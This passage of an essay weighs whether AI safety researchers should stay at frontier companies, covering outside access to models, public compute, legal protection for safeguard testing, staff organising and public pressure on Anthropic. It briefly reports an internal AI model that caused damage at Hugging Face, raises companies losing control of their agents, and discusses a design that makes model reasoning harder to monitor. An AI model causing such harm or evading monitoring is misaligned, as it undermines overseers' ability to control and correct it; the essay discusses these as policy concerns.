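The four-month lag is an average over general ability, and public weights can be further behind on the behaviour a researcher cares about. The weights usually come without the training data and rewards, so a researcher can see that a model cheats but can't find out why. The lag behind unreleased models is also longer. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and comparable public weights arrive four months after that, outsiders are seven months behind. Unreleased models can cause harm, as when an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

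A four-month delay matters little for research on detecting deception, because a good method should also work on the next model, but it could be far too long for finding out whether a company is losing control of its agents this week. So access is a strong reason to stay for people who investigate internal models or design the safeguards around a company's largest training runs. Access is a much weaker reason for people who mostly publish research on small models, and some employees have little more access than academics.

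### Improving access from outside

Any improvement in outside access raises O for everyone thinking of leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers free credits to use their models. The credits help with the cost but don't include access to weights or unreleased models, and the companies choose who gets them. Embedded evaluators now have access much closer to that of employees, but there are so few places that most safety researchers can't follow Benton from a company to METR.

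Governments have begun to provide compute. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives academics time on computers that public agencies and companies contribute. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 advanced chips, in Bristol in 2025. It has plenty of compute for experiments on existing models, but only about a twentieth of what training a frontier model took that year, and researchers in every field share it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the cluster is still a long way from operating. No government has yet offered safety researchers compute on the scale of a frontier company's.

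Outside researchers who have enough compute still face a legal problem. Companies' terms of service often forbid people to try to break a model's safeguards, even though researchers do this to test whether the safeguards work. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts, for testing in good faith. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such researchers from a federal law against bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. The next regular review is due in 2027. A voluntary promise can help in the meantime, but the company can withdraw it, even when a researcher is about to publish something damaging and most needs protection.

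SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't protect conversations with outside evaluators. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October thought they had lost their jobs over such conversations, though OpenAI disputed this.

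### Staying and organising

Employees who stay can object together. In a later post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that staff who want to stay and fight are increasingly interested in labour organisation, and that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports them. They don't need a formal union, because American law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over their working conditions, and a company can't legally fire them for it.

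Staff who strike over something unrelated to their work lose their protection against being fired, but many safety demands are also about working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or enough staff on the safety team. Alexander suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs and might worry colleagues who don't think much about catastrophe. He thinks losing the protection matters little for people whose skills are worth tens of millions of dollars, since a company would be reluctant to lose dozens of them at once.

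Organised staff could also make agreements that their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to use a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise use it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried it. If both groups made this promise, neither company would have to fear that the other would use the design first. Benton names antitrust scrutiny as an obstacle to joint restraint, and Alexander argues that workers' agreements attract less of it than agreements between companies. But he admits that this example may be close to the legal limit, and companies such as Meta or DeepSeek could still use the design.

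The law also doesn't cover supervisors, and many senior researchers manage a team. It doesn't protect staff in London, where much of Google DeepMind works. Staff can also use their collective power for purposes other than safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used a collective threat to defeat a board that had dismissed the chief executive.

Safety staff can threaten to leave more convincingly if they have somewhere to go, so LawZero and METR can strengthen the position of staff who never apply for a job there. For employees who plan to resign or report wrongdoing, Alexander recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers legal advice. He warns that a company may check how often each employee opened a leaked document. People also give themselves away by complaining internally and then leaking the same complaint. A lawyer may be able to suggest a better option than resigning,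 such as offering to stay if the company makes a specific change.

### Pressure from outside

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wants more journalists, experts and campaigners to hold the companies to account. He thinks this work has achieved a lot for the modest effort put into it, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing staff who decide that their employer is one of the bad guys. This pressure can also work within days, while a law may take years.

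His main example is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately until someone leaked it. Under the draft, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation.

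Wiblin understands why Anthropic, which has repeatedly fought with the Trump administration, would not want to give it wide discretion. He suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that one official's refusal to act wouldn't disable the whole system. After strong criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrode state law. According to Wiblin, the proposed changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate off switches, but states still could not halt a dangerous training run.

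Criticism can also force a company to explain itself. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety, including its abandoned pledge to pause and a letter to Congress that played down its models' hacking. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied at length with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model and supporting limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions. A public argument like this gives employees better evidence for deciding whether to stay, and they can check some of the claims against what they see at work.

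Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that at the start of December, Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which set out five elements he wants in AI legislation and steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. IT之家 reports that Anthropic will also slow parts of the development of its next generation of models for safety reasons. By then Anthropic had faced three months of resignations, outside criticism and open worry among its staff. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these pressures contributed, and the company may also have had its own reasons. But critics like Wiblin rely on conscientious employees to hear them and press the case internally, so these critics would have less influence over the company if such employees had already left.
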